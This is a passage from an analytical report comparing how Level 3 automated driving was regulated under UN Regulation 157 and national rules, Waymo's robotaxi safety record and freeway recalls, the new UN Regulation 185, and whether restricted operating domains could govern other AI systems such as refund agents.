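Japan wrote its rules while helping to lead the UN drafting, so they were hardly independent of Regulation 157. The transport ministry set operating conditions for each model it approved. The system in Honda's Legend could switch on in congested expressway traffic below about 30 km/h and stay on up to about 50 km/h. Honda therefore launched a slower system under its home country's rules than Regulation 157 would have allowed.

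South Korea's transport ministry published its own Level 3 standard in January 2020. It required the manufacturer to state a safe top speed and a matching minimum distance to the car in front, rather than fixing a speed limit such as 60 km/h. In other respects it was close to the UN text. For example, if the driver had not responded 10 seconds after a takeover request, the car had to slow down with its hazard lights on.

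Hyundai planned a system called Highway Driving Pilot for its Genesis G90 saloon, and Kia planned the same system for its EV9 electric SUV, at up to 80 km/h. Both companies postponed it, and neither version appears to have reached customers. The UN's speed limit does not explain this well, because Korean rules allowed a faster system, and from January 2023 so did the UN regulation.

### What the comparison supports

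| Place | Rules for Level 3 | Top speed | Who could use it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Regulation 157 | 95 km/h | Private buyers | Dropped from the renewed models |
| United States | State permits | 64 km/h | Private buyers in two states | Withdrawn |
| China | National pilot | 80 km/h | Approved organisations | Two models in trials |
| Japan | National rules, then Regulation 157 | 50 km/h | 100 leaseholders | Ended |
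| South Korea | National rules, then Regulation 157 | 80 km/h planned | Nobody | Postponed |

The fastest Level 3 system in the table is the one that Germany approved under Regulation 157. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the regulation was the main obstacle. If it had been, at least one of the other four countries should have had a faster system.

Critics can answer that the regulation influenced carmakers even where it had no legal force. Companies develop expensive systems for the world market, so a rule that covers Europe, Japan and South Korea can determine what Americans are offered. This explanation is convincing for Drive Pilot in California, and it may also apply to Hyundai and Kia, which sell many cars in Europe. It is much less convincing for General Motors, or for Chinese brands that sell mainly at home.

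Another objection is that these countries had their own restrictions. China's pilot is narrower than Regulation 157 ever was, and its new standard, like the UN's, gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over. The comparison therefore shows that the UN limits were not unusually strict and that governments that wrote their own rules were at least as cautious in practice, but it cannot show that regulation in general did not matter. A critic who thinks all of these governments were too cautious could point to China, where companies have fitted the hardware but are not allowed to switch it on.

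Level 3 stayed rare in Germany, China and the United States under different liability rules, so no single rule can be the cause. In Germany the keeper's insurer pays first, in the Chinese pilots the operating organisation is responsible for the car, and in the United States the outcome depends on state law and the courts. In both Germany and China it is uncertain who ultimately pays, which probably deters some companies, though China's carmakers are going ahead with Level 3 anyway.

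The commercial explanation gains the most support from this evidence. In Germany, the United States and China, carmakers could sell a cheaper Level 2 system that worked at motorway speeds. Level 3 had to offer much more than that to justify its cost, and no system that reached private buyers did. General Motors and Ford faced the same problem as BMW, although of the three only BMW was subject to a UN speed limit.

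The evidence is thin because it comes from five countries and a few companies that watch one another closely. China could provide a better test after July 2027. If the authorities there permit Level 3 at 120 km/h, and ordinary buyers pay extra for it even though almost every rival car already has Level 2, a higher speed limit was worth more than the German experience suggests.

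## Whether a restricted domain is a good model for deploying other AI

Regulation 157 follows a general method for introducing a risky machine. An authority lets the machine act alone only where people understand the risks, gathers evidence from its use there, and then widens the limits. Researchers have proposed a similar method for AI in railways and factories, and for general-purpose models that answer almost any question.

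The method depends on four conditions:

- The system can detect the edge of its operating domain.
- It can stop safely, or hand over to a person, when it reaches that edge.
- People use it enough to pay for it and to produce evidence.
- A workable procedure turns that evidence into a wider domain.

The system also has to be able to handle its whole domain. According to the introduction to Regulation 171, on EUR-Lex, a driver may disengage only if the system can manage every situation reasonably expected there.

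### How Regulation 157 meets the conditions

Regulation 157 set limits that a car can detect. A car can measure its own speed, and a detailed map shows whether it is on a divided motorway. The limits that Mercedes and BMW added were often harder to detect, because the car had to recognise rain, roadworks or a siren.

Every extra limit also gives a journey another way to leave the domain. If different kinds of exit occur independently and at steady rates, the rates add up:

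average uninterrupted stretch = 1 / (sum of exit rates)

Suppose that in an hour of driving, traffic exceeds the system's speed limit six times, the car loses the vehicle it must follow three times, and it meets a tunnel or roadworks once. The system would then leave its permitted domain 10 times an hour, or every six minutes on average. Removing the speed limit would raise the average to 15 minutes, and also removing the need for a vehicle ahead would raise it to an hour. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a narrow domain can be hard to stay within.

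Regulation 157 deals only moderately well with what happens when a car reaches the limits of its restricted domain. The car can always brake to a halt, but under the original text it stops in its lane if the driver does not respond to a request to take over.

The regulation did badly at getting Level 3 systems used. Most drivers could use a traffic-jam system for too few hours to justify its price, and this limited use also left regulators with little evidence. Regulators have also been slow to share the evidence they have. In April 2026, more than five years after the regulation took effect, the carmakers' association OICA proposed that authorities upload manufacturers' reports of critical incidents to a secure database within 14 days, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

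The UN followed the formal procedure for widening the permitted domain when it raised the speed limit, but it had almost no experience from customers' cars to guide the decision. The regulation had never set a test for whether the first step had succeeded. Changing a declared limit was simpler because Germany's approval authority could extend an existing approval, as it did when Mercedes went from 60 to 95 km/h.

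### Robotaxis inside their limits

Waymo also restricts where its robotaxis may go, but within that area a passenger can travel from door to door without a licence and never has to take over. People can check a map of the service area when they plan an evening, whereas drivers cannot plan when to use a system that works only in traffic jams.

A robotaxi company also knows the destination before the trip starts and can refuse a ride that would leave the service area. The owner of an S-Class will make the trip even if only part of the route is within the system's domain, so the car leaves that domain mid-journey.

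Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. This shows that a system confined to a restricted domain can attract heavy use, though not that Waymo makes a profit.

Waymo's driverless cars have been used heavily enough to produce the safety evidence that Level 3 lacks. By Waymo's count, they had driven 271 million miles (about 437 million km) without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) puts the reduction at 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers (841 / 0.82) and 185 for Waymo, or one Waymo crash every 2.4 million km.

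The human figure is an estimate, and Waymo has an interest in it. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large advantage. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

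The 5,000 traffic-jam cars in the earlier example would need about 180 years to cover the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Even that distance is too short to draw a firm conclusion about deaths, since it is less than a third of the 1.5 billion km in the earlier illustration.

### The lane closures that Waymo's cars missed

A system can miss a boundary despite all this experience, as Waymo's did on freeways. On six occasions in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

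Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled the software on 3,871 cars and began updating it on 16 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures and give cars more remote help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The remedy did not solve the problem. On 11 November, California's vehicle licensing agency, the DMV, barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on another freeway. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a viral clip of a Waymo trying to pass police who were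 holding back traffic.

The order covers only California, and the restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other freeway markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides.

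A closed lane is a harder limit for a car to detect than the edge of its service area, which is fixed on a map. Cones can appear overnight, and the car has to detect them with the same sensors and software whose weaknesses the restricted domain is meant to guard against. British insurers had raised a similar worry about Regulation 157, that a car might miss the red X above a closed motorway lane.

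These errors were rare. Waymo said during the May pause that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have made about 2.1 million passes between the first Phoenix incident and the November ban. The 16 known entries into closed areas would then be about one in every 130,000 passes. But most of those passes were probably on city streets, so the rate on freeways must have been higher.

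The errors also came in clusters. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, as expected when every car runs the same software. An 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average over the whole domain, so there may still be situations in which many cars make the same mistake. An authority that widened a domain because the average was good might add the part where the system performs worst.

The episode also shows that companies and authorities can shrink a restricted domain quickly, which is an advantage of this approach. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. City rides continued, so the public lost only the part of the service that had the problem.

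Widening a domain is slower in California. The DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, but the company then had to ask the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan dated January 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. It is sensible to make widening a domain harder than narrowing it, since the evidence that a wider domain is safe is usually weaker than the evidence of a fault.

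### The new UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its new rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26, a parallel text under a separate treaty whose parties include the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to that treaty must put the text into national law through its own procedure, and may conclude that it cannot.

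Regulation 157 relies heavily on exact requirements, such as the formula for cars that cut in. The new rules rest mainly on three other things:

- **A safety case.** Regulation 157 already requires one, but the new rules are built around it.
- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer needs audited procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the system's life.
- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer must track how the system performs on the road and report significant safety events to the authorities.

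Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Authorities can still run their own tests, and guidance proposed by the European Commission would let them test inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Tests at the boundary and beyond matter most for a restricted domain because they can show whether the car detects that it has reached the edge.

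The manufacturer describes the domain. In the draft global text, that description covers geography, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Limits that Regulation 157 wrote into its text are therefore largely left to the manufacturer to declare and justify. Regulation 185 also covers lorries, buses and some light four-wheeled vehicles, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) shows.

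### Level 3 and the future of Regulation 157

Regulation 185 covers Level 3 and distinguishes features that rely on a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). SAE has proposed clarifying that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This does not rule out a stop in a live lane, and a Canadian proposal from September still lists "stopped in lane" among the possible resting positions.

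Regulation 185 will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent formal notice of it to the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force six months after the notice unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. This conflicts with UN News, which expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

Regulation 157 will probably remain in force alongside the new regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party sent the forum's June session an amendment that would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157. The forum adopted roughly 90 amendments to existing regulations at that session, probably including this one. If so, a carmaker could seek approval for a motorway system under either regulation.

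By contrast, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech, predicts that manufacturers will need approval under the new regulation to sell cars at Level 3 or above in the EU. That is hard to reconcile with the amendment, which would hardly be needed if Regulation 157 were about to lapse. The EU also has to update its own law, because its rules for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) left the approval of less automated ones to Regulation 157.

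### What the new approach leaves unsettled

The new regulation should make it easier to widen the restricted domain. A manufacturer with a good safety case for driving at 130 km/h in the rain can apply for approval without waiting for the UN to rewrite a speed limit. However, the approval authority must then judge whether the safety case is good enough.

The UN is still working out how authorities should do this. The group responsible expects at least two more rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and its mandate sets a deadline of January 2029 for proposals. It has yet to finish a common vocabulary for describing domains. Without one, two manufacturers could both declare "light rain" and mean different things.

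According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain reported in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment and some assessments had no matching requirement. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety group ETSC want clearer rules for handing control back to the driver. One of their proposals would require a Level 3 car to stop safely by itself when there is too little time for a safe handover. This would help with the main weakness of Level 3, its dependence on a person who may not be ready to take over.

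Japan has raised a problem with end-to-end driving systems that also affects AI outside cars. These systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision. They can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but engineers may struggle to explain a decision, reproduce it, or find the cause of a crash. A safety case usually divides a system into parts and gives evidence for each, which is much harder with a single model.

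Deciding what belongs in a domain can be hard. In May, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some delegates asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question.

Drivers also have to understand the domain's limits. The motoring federation FIA points out that showing that a car can perform a driving task does not ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to use the system safely. Robotaxi companies largely avoid this problem because their passengers do not have to know where the domain ends.

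### Proposals for other kinds of AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that evaluators cannot assess the risk of a general-purpose AI model when nobody has defined where it will operate, because it has too many possible applications and therefore too many possible harms. Khlaaf proposes using operating domains outside driving, which means describing the specific conditions in which a system is supposed to behave properly and assessing hazards within them.

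A model that makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 answers may be acceptable for suggesting recipes but not for calculating drug doses. The error rate will also depend on the questions the model is asked, so a single figure means little until someone defines the use.

Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, which here means designing a system's goals and behaviour to match human values. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still harm someone. A restricted domain can limit harm whether the fault lies in the software or in what its makers intended.

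Engineers often estimate hardware safety from how frequently parts fail at random. Khlaaf argues that this does not work for software, because software failures are systematic and come from the design. The failure of the seven Waymo cars that drove between the cones fits this description. More cars with the same software would not have provided a backup.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, goes further, arguing that what engineers developed for automated driving could be applied to every use of AI. One of its examples is a model for finding welding defects in photographs. This is a favourable case because a factory can control the camera, the lighting and the parts being photographed. The paper states the broader claim as a belief, and the example does little to support it.

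Both works borrow the idea of a restricted domain from automated driving in general. Comparing it with Regulation 157 in particular goes beyond their argument and makes the idea look less promising for other AI, because a sound technical boundary did not make the first Level 3 products useful.

Long before modern AI, medical regulators similarly approved devices for a stated use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image, but only for adults with diabetes and only if the image is good enough. American law also lets manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved, so they know what they must prove before making those changes. Regulation 157 gave carmakers no comparable way to get a plan for widening a domain approved.

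Aviation is closer to driving. In its guidance, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks developers of machine-learning systems to define an operational design domain and monitor whether inputs stay inside it.

The EU's AI Act uses a looser concept, a system's "intended purpose", which it defines as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. This limit is written in a document, and a user can cross it without the system detecting it. It resembles Regulation 171 more than Regulation 157, because Regulation 171 also allows manufacturers to declare some limits that the system cannot detect. A driver supervises a Level 2 car when it crosses such a limit, but an AI system that acts alone may have no one supervising it.

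### Edges in an office or a conversation

The main objection to extending the model is that many uses of AI have no equivalent of a motorway barrier. In some cases, though, software can provide one. If a company lets an AI agent handle refunds of up to €50 on orders from the past 30 days, ordinary software can enforce both limits. The payment system will reject a €60 refund even if the agent approves it.

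The company also wants the agent to handle only routine complaints, which is much harder to enforce. A customer might mention in a fourth message that the product caught fire and burned a child. The refund is still €30 and the order is still recent, but the case now needs a person. Only the AI model is in a position to detect this. Like Waymo with the cones, the company therefore depends on the judgement it was trying to restrict.

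It is therefore easier to limit what an AI system can do than to limit the situations in which it acts. Limits on actions can be stronger for software than for a car, since a company can withhold passwords, cap spending or require a person's signature. A cautious company could rely mainly on such limits and allow only actions that would do little damage even if the system misunderstands the situation.

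Researchers are trying to make the boundaries of situations easier to detect. Experts usually define a domain by hand, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes building it from recorded examples. Each example becomes an anchor point, and a mathematical function measures how close a new situation is to it. In a simple version of this idea, a situation x is inside the domain if

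k(x, x₁) + k(x, x₂) + … + k(x, xₙ) ≥ t

where x₁ to xₙ are the recorded examples, k is large for similar situations and small for different ones, and t is a threshold that the engineers choose.

Judging whether an input is within the domain by its similarity to familiar inputs makes sense for temperature or visibility, where nearby values usually have similar effects, but it is less reliable for language. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word and call for opposite decisions. A measure of similarity could easily treat a dangerous request as a familiar one.

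Testing every situation is impossible even on the road. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes this point and recommends that tests instead cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Just 10 characteristics with five possible values each produce 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations. Engineers can at least agree on many of the characteristics that matter for driving, such as speed, light and road type, but there is no comparable list for an open conversation.

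The table compares four uses. The refund agent and the open conversation are hypothetical examples, and the entries are judgements rather than test results.

| Use | Can the system detect the edge? | What happens when it stops? | How would anyone learn of errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Mostly, if the camera and parts stay the same | An inspector checks the part | Later tests can find missed defects |
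| Retinal screening | It can reject a poor image but may not know that the patient is outside the approved group | An eye specialist examines the patient | Follow-up examinations |
| Refund agent | The amount, yes; an unusual complaint, often not | The customer waits for an employee | Customers report refusals but seldom overpayments |
| Open conversation | Seldom | A person in distress may be left without help | Often nobody checks the answer |

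### Whether AI systems would produce better evidence

AI services can produce evidence about their error rates faster than any Level 3 fleet could, because people use them much more. If the refund agent handled 100,000 requests a day, it would complete three million in a month. By the earlier rule, three million requests without a serious error would show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in a million requests.

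That calculation assumes someone notices every error. A crash is hard to miss, but a bad refund or faulty advice may look like ordinary work. If reviewers catch only one serious error in ten, three million requests with no known error show only that the true rate is probably below one in 100,000. The record may also be a poor guide if future requests differ from past ones, for example because of a new product or a new kind of fraud.

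Companies and regulators could address some of these problems by having people check a random sample of completed tasks. They could also set the conditions for widening the system's domain before the first customer uses it. For the refund agent, the limit might rise from €50 to €200 after reviewers have checked 10,000 random cases and found no more than five serious errors, an observed error rate of at most one in 2,000. A company may consider this too lenient for payments of €200, but it would at least have to decide before it had a stake in the result.

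The usefulness of a restricted domain also depends on whether the system can complete whole tasks within it. Waymo takes passengers on a complete journey, whereas Drive Pilot drove its owners for only scattered parts of one. Similarly, if an AI agent can resolve simple refunds from the first message to the payment, an employee doesn't have to work on those cases at all. An agent that keeps stopping to ask for help may save very little work, and the interruptions may make the employee's work worse.

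Regulation 157 also left Level 3 systems competing with less restricted Level 2 systems, which carmakers could sell instead. An AI company facing strict limits on systems that act alone could likewise sell an unrestricted system and tell users to check every result. Some users would check carefully at first and then less often as the results improved. If the rules restrict only systems that officially act alone, much of the risk may move to systems that people supervise in name only.
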